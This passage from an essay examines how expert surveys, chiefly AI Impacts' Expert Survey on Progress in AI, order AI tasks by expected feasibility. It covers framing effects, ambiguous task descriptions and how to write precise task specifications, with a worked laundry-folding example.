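# Using Expert Judgement to Order AI Tasks by Difficulty

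## What experts know about AI tasks and what an ordering says

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) regularly ask the people who build it when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as translating a text or folding laundry. They pool the answers to get an expected date for each task, and these dates put the tasks in order. The method is appealing because people who work with AI every day seem to know more about which tasks are hard for machines than they can write down.

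Building a payment-processing website from scratch and installing the electrical wiring in a house, two tasks from the largest series of such surveys, illustrate this knowledge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that in 2023, AI researchers gave the website at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028 and put the wiring later. Most people in the field would probably have given the same order without much thought. If asked why, they might have mentioned the amount of code on the internet or the trouble robots have with cable in tight spaces. Those are good reasons, but they don't give a rule for ranking other pairs of tasks. A rule that puts screen work before physical work, for example, would conflict with other answers in the same survey. Respondents expected machines to fold laundry within ten years, and they put proving publishable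 mathematical theorems, which needs no hands, among the latest tasks on the list.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit, meaning that a person can use it in judging or acting but cannot fully state it. Chess players and firefighters are the standard examples, since both recognise patterns faster than they can explain them. Putting such knowledge into words is slow. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews with specialists to turn their unstated standards for judging AI output into explicit criteria. A survey takes far less time because it collects experts' verdicts without their reasons. Nobody can then inspect those reasons, so a verdict might be knowledge or a hunch that many people share.

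### A date, an order or a difficulty

Surveys mostly ask experts for dates, either as a single year or, better, as probabilities for several years. Dates help anyone with a deadline. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, says that the date of "high-level machine intelligence", the stage at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, determines how long regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. But a date depends on the expert's view of the overall pace of AI, and that view changes. AI researchers' pooled estimate of the year by which high-level machine intelligence has an even chance of arriving was 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2042 in one from late 2024.

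A milestone is a task whose first achievement by AI someone is trying to forecast. An ordering gives the sequence in which milestones are expected, with or without dates, and is a more modest claim than a forecast of the dates themselves. If an expert expects everything to take twice as long as it really will, all her dates will be wrong but her ordering will still be right. An ordering is therefore useful to people who must decide what to prepare for first but distrust all forecasts of pace. They can also treat reaching an early milestone as a sign that the next ones are closer.

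*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), for example, splits its 2016 forecasts for four occupations by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. The figures are median estimates of how many years after 2016 machines could take over each job.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
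| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |

Experts who disagree widely about when AI will automate occupations can still agree on the order. North Americans expected the automation of salespeople to take twice as long as Asians did, and Europeans and North Americans differed by more than forty years on AI researchers. Yet the European and North American orders are identical, and the Asian order differs only on truck drivers and salespeople, which are nearly tied. However, four occupations spread over a century are easy to order, and experts can agree on an order that is wrong.

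Forecast dates always imply an ordering of tasks, but the ordering can depend on the probability level used to compare them. If experts give task A a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040, and task B a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2036, then A comes first at the 10% level and B comes first at the 50% level. Someone worried about early surprises would therefore rank the tasks differently from someone planning for the most likely case.

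A difficulty rating grades a task on some scale, such as how often current systems fail at it or how long a skilled person needs for it, but doesn't predict when AI will be able to do it. People who build tests for AI want such ratings because a good test needs items from easy to hard. Ratings can also be used in questions about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software work that takes a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The difficulty was the same for all of them, yet these dates span nine years. Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to the order in which AI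 will master tasks, since a hard task that every laboratory is working on can be solved before an easy one that nobody bothers with.

### Feasible, achieved and widely used

Forecasters also have to define the event they are predicting. In the surveys that Grace and her co-authors run, a task counts as feasible when a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This removes commercial interest from the question and brings the answer closer to a judgement about the technology itself.

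It is also harder to check when a task became feasible than when a system first did it. The first success shows only that the task was feasible by then, and it may have been feasible for years. If no system has done the task, it may be beyond the technology, or no one may have tried. Two tasks can therefore be achieved in a different order from the one in which they became feasible.

Wide use of AI for a task can lag well behind the ability to do it. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. Those are one person's guesses, but a delay of that size could easily change the order of tasks, so an ordering by feasibility is a poor substitute for an ordering by effect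 on employment. Self-driving trucks, for example, have to get past regulators before they are common on the roads, unlike programs that write pop songs.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the task-by-task forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times and lists the rounds in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each time, it contacted people who had recently published at leading AI research venues.

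| Round | When people answered | Where the invited authors had published | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May to June 2016 | Two machine-learning conferences (NIPS, ICML) | 352 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | The same two (NIPS now called NeurIPS) | 738 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 |

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. For the latest round, published in September 2026, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies. According to the article, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its names. The survey is therefore most likely to miss the people with the most recent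 tacit knowledge of the strongest systems.

The 2016 list had 32 tasks and the 2023 list had 39. Charts show each task under a short label, such as "fold laundry" or "Top 40 Pop Song", while a task appendix gives the longer description. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tested questions on trial respondents who thought aloud as they answered, and has kept the wording almost unchanged between rounds, with minor edits to some task descriptions. Half of the respondents estimate how probable a task is by a given year (fixed-years questions), and the other half estimate the year by which it reaches a given probability (fixed-probabilities questions).

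Each respondent sees only part of the list, which keeps the survey short. In 2023 each person judged four tasks, drawn at random, which gave about 250 estimates per task; in 2016 some tasks had as few as 24. A list of 39 tasks contains 741 pairs, and a person who judges four tasks compares at most six of those pairs. If the draw was even, only about twenty of the 250 people who judged a given task also judged any particular other one. The analysts therefore assemble the full ordering from separate groups of people, and no expert stated that ordering or had the chance to review it and object.

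The dates also shift unevenly from one round to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks common to both rounds and later dates for the other 11. If experts had only changed their minds about the pace of AI, all the dates would have moved in the same direction. Some of the movement must therefore be noise or a change in the relative position of tasks.

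### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In their write-up of the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues questioned whether AI experts can foresee AI progress. A long study of political forecasting by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But Grace and colleagues pointed to steady long-run trends that experts could use, both in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy and in AI performance at games and computer vision. They added that pooled predictions tend to beat those of a random individual.

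Psychologists have worked out more general conditions for expert competence. In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) argued that earlier studies had reached opposite verdicts on experts because they had looked at different fields. Decision researchers had studied fields concerned with human behaviour, like clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had studied static ones like physics. He thought competence depends on the task as well as the person, and is strongest where problems can be broken into parts, answers can be checked against standards, and feedback is regular. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one known for cataloguing the errors of intuition and the other for studying its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed to test intuitive expertise by whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had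 the opportunity to learn its regularities. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler connect these conditions by arguing that learning needs immediate and accurate feedback, and that experience can supply accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

A researcher who trains speech-recognition systems meets all these conditions to some degree when the survey asks her about transcribing speech. Her experiments end with an error rate, often within days. She can split the problem into accents, background noise and rare words, and she has a view on each. She has watched error rates fall for as long as she has been in the field. But her practice is in guessing whether the next change to a system will help, which is a narrower skill than the survey calls for. A ten-year forecast gets feedback only after ten years, and the median career length among the 2016 respondents was six,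 so the typical respondent had never seen such a forecast of their own come due. Her sense of which tasks will be solved first is probably better founded, because within a few years she can watch several easier versions of a problem be solved before the harder ones.

The same researcher would have less to go on when judging how hard it is for a robot to wire a house. Robots' progress may follow regular patterns, but she has no experience with them, and no result from her own work will ever correct her. She can break the job into parts, but only the parts an outsider would notice. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the finding that experts see a problem's deep structure where novices see its surface. She is close to a novice on wiring, so she would probably rely on surface cues, such as how hard the job looks for a person.

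Because the survey assigns tasks at random, most of its answers must be of this distant kind. Pooling answers from 250 people only reduces errors that run in different directions, so any mistaken impression they all share would remain.

Some of the survey data suggest that skill plays little part in the most distant judgements. In 2016 neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's date for high-level machine intelligence, although one might expect experience to matter if the dates drew on something researchers learn on the job. Region did predict the date. The pooled forecast was 30 years for people who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those from North America. This is the vaguest and largest question in the survey, however, and the result may not carry over to tasks such as transcribing speech. Experts also disagree widely on narrower questions far from everyday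 AI work. The overview *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that AI experts' recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress but have been better than superforecasters'.

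### Ill-defined and well-specified tasks

People can get feedback only if they can tell whether the thing happened. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) summarises a related distinction made in 1973 by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who separated well-defined from ill-defined problems partly by whether criteria exist for testing a solution. The paper gives sorting a list as an example of a well-defined task and developing a representation of a business strategy as an example of an ill-defined one.

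For forecasting, the distinction has to apply to a task's description, because that is all the expert sees. A task is well-specified if competent readers of its description, given all the facts about a system, would agree on whether the system had done it. "Put these thousand names in alphabetical order" is well-specified. A task is ill-defined if its description is so loose that such readers would disagree, as they would over "draw up a good representation of this company's strategy". One director might accept a tidy diagram, and another might want an account that predicts what the company's rivals will do.

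The same activity can be well-specified or ill-defined, depending on how it is described. "Sort these books sensibly" is ill-defined, and the strategy task would be much closer to well-specified if its description named the judges and the score they had to award. A precise description doesn't make a task easy. A Millennium Prize Problem is stated exactly, yet mathematicians have struggled with it for decades. A loose description can cover both an easy task and a hard one, so two experts with identical views about AI may still give dates many years apart.

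## How loose task descriptions make expert answers unreliable

An expert's date for a task depends on her view of AI and on what she takes the task to be, but readers of the survey see only the date. A loose description directly causes two problems. Experts may picture different tasks when they read it, and when the predicted year arrives, they may be unable to agree on who was right. A loose description also makes two other problems more likely, though both can occur with precisely worded tasks. An expert may give inconsistent answers when the wording of the question changes, or she may give a number that would suit any hard problem without thinking much about this one.

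### Two readings of the same words

Suppose ten experts hold the same views about AI. Task X's description can be read as an easy task, which they would all put at 3 years, or a hard one, which they would all put at 20. Task C is clearly described, and they all put it at 8 years. If six experts take the easy reading of X, the median answer (the midpoint once the answers are in order) is 3 years, and X comes before C. If only four do, the median is 20 years, and X comes after C. A change in how two experts read the description is enough to reverse the order, even though all ten agree about AI.

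If experts split evenly between the easy and hard readings of X, the median is 11.5 years, which no expert estimated for either version. Using the mean doesn't solve the problem. The mean is 13.2 years with four easy readers and 9.8 with six, so X comes after C in both cases, but with eight it falls to 6.4 and X comes before C. Surveying more people measures the share of easy readers more precisely, but the order still depends on that share.

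AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the 2016 list of task descriptions in full, and experts could easily interpret some of them differently. One task is to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". An expert who thinks only of the music would probably give an earlier date than one who thinks the song must enter the charts, which also takes promotion and perhaps a famous singer. Another task is to explain a game-playing machine's moves in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", but laymen differ in which explanations feel that way to them.

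*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the spread of the 2016 answers for twenty of the tasks. The table shows, for five of them, how many years respondents expected it to take before the task had an even chance of being feasible.

| Task | A quarter said at most | Median | A quarter said at least | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
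| Transcribe speech | 5 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 6 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Explain moves in a game | 3 | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Match the best in the Putnam competition | 11 | 35 | 65 | 18 |

A wide spread of answers doesn't prove that a task description is loose. The explanation task has the widest relative spread of the twenty tasks, which is what two readings of its description would produce. But the Putnam competition comes second, and it is an undergraduate mathematics contest whose problems have known solutions. Few respondents can have doubted what it means to do as well as the best entrants. They disagreed about AI, and some of the disagreement over explaining moves may be of the same kind. Finding out would require asking the experts what they had pictured, and the survey collected only their numbers.

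### All tasks and all occupations

The largest known effect of wording concerns two questions that should have nearly the same answer. One is the question about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The other is about "full automation of labor", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases respondents are to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible and not about what people will adopt. Grace and colleagues give these years for an even chance:

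| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks, but respondents put it roughly seventy to a hundred years later. Respondents who gave probabilities in 2016 also gave very different answers for the two. Their median chance of full automation within twenty years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

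The answers also imply an impossible order, in which machines can do every task before they can do the work of one occupation. Among those who gave dates in 2016, the median estimate was 40 years for all tasks and 50 years for the work of an AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what causes the gap. To the extent that the two questions describe the same event, they regard the gap as a framing effect, a change in answers caused only by how a question is presented. They add that respondents may see a looser connection between tasks and occupations than logic requires, and that other differences between the questions may have mattered. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may have led them to give earlier dates. The question about occupations came after respondents had given dates for truck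 drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated.

This last step could explain a good deal of the gap. In 2016 the median was 100 years for the occupation that respondents had named themselves and 90 years for all occupations. Many people seem to have thought of the hardest job they could and then given roughly the same date for all occupations. Someone asked about "every task" without this preparation may think of typical tasks and forget the awkward ones. If so, answers to the tasks question are too early for its literal meaning, and answers to the occupations question may be closer to what respondents would say on reflection. But the published figures can't confirm this, because the preamble, the series of jobs and the wording all changed together. In 2023, different groups also answered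 the two questions, 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations, so the gap doesn't show that any one person contradicted herself. However, the survey software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views about AI.

Experts give later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, so a single chart that mixes the two can mislead. AI Impacts warns about a timeline on which "math research" comes well before "AI researcher". "Math research" is the label for a narrow task, proving publishable theorems, while "AI researcher" is a whole job, and its date comes from the series of questions that produces late answers. The order therefore doesn't show that research in AI is harder to automate than research in mathematics. Comparisons within either set of questions avoid this problem.

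### Years or probabilities

Experts' answers also depend on whether they are asked to name a year for a fixed probability or a probability for a fixed year. In 2023, people who named the year in which AI would have an even chance of being able to do all tasks put it 17 years away. The answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019, although they caution that it wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested.

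Individual tasks show the inconsistency without any curve-fitting. In 2016, half of the respondents who gave dates for the Top 40 song expected an even chance within ten years. If the respondents who gave probabilities had agreed, their median for ten years would have been at least 50%, but it was 27.5%. The gap was larger for beating the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players have played. The median date for an even chance was eight and a half years away, yet the median probability given for ten years was only 10%.

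The task descriptions were the same in both forms of the question, so loose descriptions alone can't explain the difference in answers. But they may make it easier for the form of the question to sway people. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on the surveys, cites a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Alexander suggests that people with no settled opinion make one up on the spot, and that small differences in wording can then influence it. Many of the experts work on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about AI producing a hit song.

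The form of the question would not damage an ordering if it moved every task alike, for example by doubling all the dates, but its effect is uneven. AI Impacts wrote that people consistently give later forecasts when they state probabilities. Levermore (2023) disagreed in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He sampled ten tasks and counted five as later when respondents gave probabilities, three as the same and two as earlier. One of his five, transcribing speech, seems to be a slip, because its median date was ten years away and its median chance within ten years was 65%, which makes it earlier. With that correction, four tasks move later, three stay the same and three move earlier.

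The complete 2016 results show the same thing. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median date of exactly ten years, so they would tie in a ranking by date. Among respondents who gave probabilities, however, the median chance of achieving these tasks within ten years ranged from 20% for working out the physical laws of a virtual world to 65% for transcribing speech. Seven of the fifteen tasks had medians below 50%, five had medians of exactly 50%, and three had medians above it.

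Some tasks change order depending on whether they are ranked by median date or by probability within ten years. The high-school history essay has an earlier date than transcribing speech (7 years against 10) but a much lower probability (25% against 65%). Pairing each of the thirteen tasks that have a median date of less than ten years with each of the fifteen ten-year tasks gives 195 pairs. The order by probability matches the order by date in 99 of them, reverses it in 72 and is tied in 24. Three tasks account for 41 of the reversals: the essay, the Go task, and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it.

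The two forms agree much more closely at the ends of the list. Angry Birds, StarCraft and poker have the highest ten-year probabilities and are among the earliest tasks by date. A best-selling novel, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems come last by either measure. Some of the reordering in between must be due to chance, because different people answered the two forms, and each form drew only 10 to 29 answers per task on the twenty tasks that Zhang and colleagues tabulate. Two groups of that size would produce some reversals even if they answered identical questions. The results don't show how many of the 72 reversals are due to the wording, but they show that a difference of two or three years between tasks in the middle of the 2016 list carries little information.

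### A number for any hard problem

The fifteen tasks tied at ten years include assembling any LEGO set, writing a simple sorting program and running a five-kilometre race faster than any human. Separate reasoning about each task is unlikely to have led to the same round number. Alexander suspects that many experts were not really estimating, and may have picked a number that conveys "hard, but not impossible" and sounds supportive of the people working on the problem. He compares this to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about thirty years away, no matter when people make them.

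If experts estimate the actual date when AI will be able to do a task, their forecast should stay at the same calendar year until they learn something new. If they instead pick a number of years that sounds right, their forecast should move one year later every year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast for the median task moved three years later, halfway between no change and the full six years.

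The 2022 answers also bunch together, this time at exactly five years ahead. On Alexander's list, sixteen of the 32 tasks had a date of 2027. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the description. A question about a task already achieved might have confused respondents, so he also looked at five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the survey closed. The experts had put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

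Some experts may have given late answers because they set a higher standard than the judges, rather than out of habit. An expert who pictured a machine taking a seat at the actual tournament could reasonably have said in 2022 that no machine had won it, which is the same answer habit would produce. Habit also can't explain the largest changes. Between the two surveys, the date for publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier and the date for the Putnam competition moved 24 years earlier, so respondents clearly took some news into account.

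When experts answer out of habit, an ordering of tasks mainly loses detail. Alexander describes answers of about three years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for medium ones and about fifty for hard ones. These three groups can still be in the right order, but they don't show which tasks within a group are harder. The grouping also depends on how hard a task sounds, and a short, loose description gives the expert little else to judge by.

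### When nobody can say who was right

The surveys' definition of "feasible" makes outcomes hard to judge, because a task that no system has done may still be feasible. Levermore adds that some labs may not disclose what they have done. In early 2023 he judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. That interval is wide for a question about the past, partly because of the definition and partly because two graders can read the task descriptions differently.

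In 2022, Zhang and colleagues noted that no program had yet beaten the best human players at Angry Birds. The task may have been feasible but untried by any large lab, since most winners of the annual competition came from universities with modest computing power. The organisers thought instead that the methods of the time were unsuited to it. Because either explanation was possible, no one could have told whether an expert who had predicted "feasible by 2020" was right.

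In their own 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is much easier to check. But experts must then also predict whether anyone will choose to do the task and announce it, a question the older definition had set aside.

The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when they would be achieved, which complicates comparisons between the two. Zhang and colleagues reason that a task can't be achieved before it is feasible, so a later date in 2019 might only reflect the stricter wording, while an earlier one must mean that opinions had changed. Forecasts moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones common to both surveys, including the best-selling novel by about 25 years and the Putnam competition by about 29.

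This reasoning assumes that the task stayed the same, but some descriptions changed between 2016 and 2019. The LEGO task required a robot with non-specialised hardware in 2016 but allowed specialised hardware in 2019, and its date moved earlier, from 2035 to 2028. The history essay was for a high-school class in 2016 but was a ten-page essay for a college class in 2019, and its date moved later, from 2025 to 2027. Both dates moved in the direction one would expect if respondents had read the descriptions carefully, which is mildly encouraging. However, the comparison labelled "Assemble LEGO" is between two different tasks.

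The order of the tasks also changed. Winning at Atari games rose from eleventh of the 18 to second, while telephone banking fell from second to seventh. Real news about game-playing systems may explain the first change, and a delay between ability and public use may explain the second. But the definitions, the descriptions and most of the respondents were also new, so the data can't show what caused either change.

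### The same people three years later

One part of the 2019 survey avoids most of these complications. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers about high-level machine intelligence. These 49 people got the same definition and form of question as in 2016. Their pooled date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance.

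These people's views seemed to change differently depending on the form of the question. Among the 27 who named years, the median went from 47 years in 2016 to 40 years in 2019, or from about 2063 to about 2059. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence within forty years fell from 22% to 10%. A separate test found that only the second group's change was significant. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have reported either that opinion was steady or that AI researchers had lost confidence.

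For any single task, at most ten people gave estimates in both 2016 and 2019. That is too few to support averages, but their answers show how much one person's estimate can change. The only person who gave both estimates for the Putnam competition said 200 years in 2016 and 5 years in 2019. The only one who did so for a best-selling novel went from 50 years to 70. The change in the Putnam estimate could be a sensible response to three years of progress, or both answers could be guesses by someone who had no real opinion either time.

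If experts had an underlying view of the pace of AI, those who expected human-level machine intelligence early should also have expected the individual milestones early. In another result from 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between 782 milestone forecasts by 266 respondents and the same people's dates for human-level intelligence. The question about human-level intelligence may be too vague to have much to do with specific tasks such as folding laundry. But the result is also evidence that few experts are wrong by the same factor on every task, an error that would leave their ordering intact.

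## Writing task descriptions that experts read the same way

AI Impacts' list of tasks grew out of a public request in March 2016, when Grace (2016) asked readers of the project's blog for concrete tasks that AI couldn't yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. She wanted tasks from many subfields and of widely varying difficulty. She preferred tasks close to existing, fairly narrow projects, because those are easier to think about. A five-kilometre race against human runners met that condition, but an interpretive dance-off did not, because it calls for a broad mixture of skills.

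Her post contained thirteen draft tasks, and most of them were changed before the survey that May. The speech transcription task moved from a quiet room to a noisy one. The task of recognising a new kind of object allowed about ten examples in the draft but only one in the survey. The team banned specialised hardware in the LEGO task. In the StarCraft task, they specified that the system sees only a video of the screen and must win at least half its games. They also dropped the draft's human-like limit on moves per second, so a machine could win partly by clicking faster than any person.

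Each of these edits makes the task noticeably easier or harder, and so should move its date.

### The parts of an appendix entry

An entry in a task appendix should begin with what the system receives and where it works. The seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 do this well. Each has a starting point, such as a one-sentence instruction or a set of specifications, and rules out further human input. For wiring a house, the machine also gets whatever information a human would get about the building. The descriptions of the older tasks are less precise. The one for the history essay, for instance, leaves open whether a person may read a draft and ask for changes.

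A task description should also specify whom the machine is compared with. "As well as a human" could mean as well as a novice, a professional or the best in the world, and AI can reach these levels years apart. For example, one of the survey's two Atari tasks requires the system to outperform professional game testers on every Atari game, while the other requires it to outperform novices on half of the games after twenty minutes of practice.

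The standard of success needs to specify both how well the AI must do the task and how often. A robot that folds one shirt in ten perfectly succeeds too rarely to be useful in a shop. Only two of the 32 tasks from 2016 include a percentage in their standard. The StarCraft task requires winning half of all games, which is a success rate over repeated attempts. In the novice Atari task, the 50% is instead the share of Atari games the AI must succeed at. Translating speech after learning from subtitled films has no standard of quality.

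Limiting the training data can turn a solved problem into an unsolved one. By the time of the 2016 survey, the program AlphaGo had beaten a top human player at Go, so the survey's Go task limits practice to the number of games the best players have played. According to the task description, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and the champion Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, so the limit cuts practice by a factor of roughly 2,000.

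Task descriptions should also specify limits on time and money. Under the surveys' definition of "feasible", a lab has a year to build the system, but none of the 39 descriptions limits what the system may cost to run. High-level machine intelligence, by contrast, has to be cheaper than human workers. An expert who expects capable but very expensive systems could reasonably predict early dates for every task on the list and a late date for high-level machine intelligence.

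The author must then choose between feasibility and public achievement as the event to forecast. If both matter, they need separate questions.

Finally, the entry should specify who judges the result. For reading a text aloud, the survey requires that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's. A complete entry would also give the number of listeners, what they know about the recordings, and what happens if they disagree.

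Words such as "now" and "today" change meaning when a survey runs for years. In both 2016 and 2023, the subtitled-film task allowed training data "of the kind used now", although the data that labs used had changed greatly between those years. The 2023 description of recognising an object seen once still included the note that deep networks currently often need hundreds of examples. The team did update other notes, such as a 2016 statement that some Atari games "have posed problems" for a well-known system, which later said that they "initially posed problems". Replacing "now" with a date would keep the task fixed.

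### The clarity test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining someone who knows every fact about the future and asking whether that person could answer it without first asking what it meant. The writer can have a colleague play this person, then edit the task description wherever the colleague asks for clarification, until the remaining ambiguities are too small to change anyone's date by much.

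The table sets the chart labels of four tasks beside the descriptions that respondents read.

| Label | Description in the task appendix |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Do the folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" |
| Angry Birds (superhuman) | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players", with a note about an annual AI competition |
| Top 40 Pop Song | "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", delivered as a complete audio file |
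| Simple Python code given spec and examples | "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", given only a definition of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted |

The laundry description is much more specific than its label, "fold laundry", which might suggest a slow household robot. The description requires the robot to fold as fast and as well as a shop worker. It doesn't specify which garments the robot must handle, whether they arrive in a heap, how quality is measured or how often the robot may fail. It also doesn't specify whether the robot may be a machine built only for folding, whereas the LEGO description rules out a machine built only for its task.

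The word "new" in the Angry Birds task usefully excludes a program that has memorised solutions to known levels. The clairvoyant colleague would still ask how many levels to count, whether the machine must win each one or only have the higher total, and who the best players are. These gaps matter less than the ones in the laundry task, because a program that was clearly better than everyone would pass under almost any answers to these questions. They would probably shift the date only a little.

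The Top 40 task fails the test in a more basic way. It asks for an audio file, so the system clearly must produce sound and not just a melody and lyrics. But "good enough" doesn't require the song to enter the charts, so even a person who knew every future chart couldn't say whether an unreleased song had passed. An author could make the task answerable by requiring the song to enter the chart, though marketing would then affect the result, or by asking listeners to compare it with current hits, which measures something slightly different.

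The Python description is the longest of the four, but it has become ambiguous. The system is "given only" a definition and some examples, which could mean that it receives nothing else when it starts the task, or that it has never learned anything else about sorting. The second reading was natural in 2016, when researchers were training small networks to work out procedures from examples. But the training data of a language model trained on code from the internet includes many sorting programs, so the task is much easier for it under the first reading than under the second. Specifying the permitted training data would have prevented this ambiguity.

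A task can have several labels even within one publication. Grace and colleagues call one task "Fake new song by specific artist" in a chart and "Taylor Swift" in a table, although the description mentions the singer only as an example. The same table labels the Go task "Win Go after 50k games", which presents an estimate of how many games one champion has played as a condition of the task. Anyone who compares or grades forecasts should therefore use the descriptions in the task appendix.

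### One entry in full

Here is the laundry task rewritten with all the parts. The numbers are illustrative, and another author could defend different ones.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | A robot folds a heap of clean clothes and stacks them by type. |
| Input and setting | The heap holds 40 dry adult garments: ten T-shirts, ten long-sleeved shirts, ten pairs of trousers and ten jumpers. It lies on a table in an ordinary, well-lit room. Nobody touches, steers or advises the robot after switching it on. |
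| Human compared | The median of 21 clothing-store employees with at least six months in the job, who fold heaps made up in the same way. |
| Standard | Over 20 heaps, the robot's average time is no longer than the median employee's, and its average score for neatness is no lower. |
| Reliability | The robot finishes at least 19 of the 20 heaps and damages no garment. |
| Training | Any data and any amount of practice, but none with the garments used in the test. |
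| Cost | No limit on the price of the robot or the cost of running it. The robot may be built for folding alone. |
| Event | The first public test that meets these conditions. |
| Judges | Three store managers with no link to the developer score photographs of each stack from 1 to 5, without knowing who folded it. The middle score counts. |

The standard uses averages because requiring the robot to match the median employee on 19 heaps out of 20 would demand much more folding skill than the original description does. Even an employee of exactly median skill would match the median on only about half of her heaps. Setting a separate rate for finished heaps lets the entry require reliability without raising the level of skill.

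The clarity test still reveals a gap, because the description doesn't define the robot's time for a heap it never finishes. The author could add that the judges stop the clock after an hour and count the full hour. The 21 employees could also come from a country where shops fold clothes in an unusual way, but few forecasters would change their dates over that.

The new entry is also about public achievement instead of feasibility. Forecasters should give a later date for it, because somebody must first recruit 21 shop workers and hold a test. An author who wants to learn only about the technology can keep the test conditions and ask when a well-resourced lab could pass the test within a year of deciding to try.

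### What happened when the OECD improved its questions

The fullest evidence on whether such care improves expert judgement comes from AI and the Future of Skills, a project of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs international tests of skills. The project is a useful check on wording because it mainly asked experts what current AI could do, with only a few questions about the future. Disagreements about the present can't come from different guesses about the pace of progress, so the experts must know different things or be reading the question differently.

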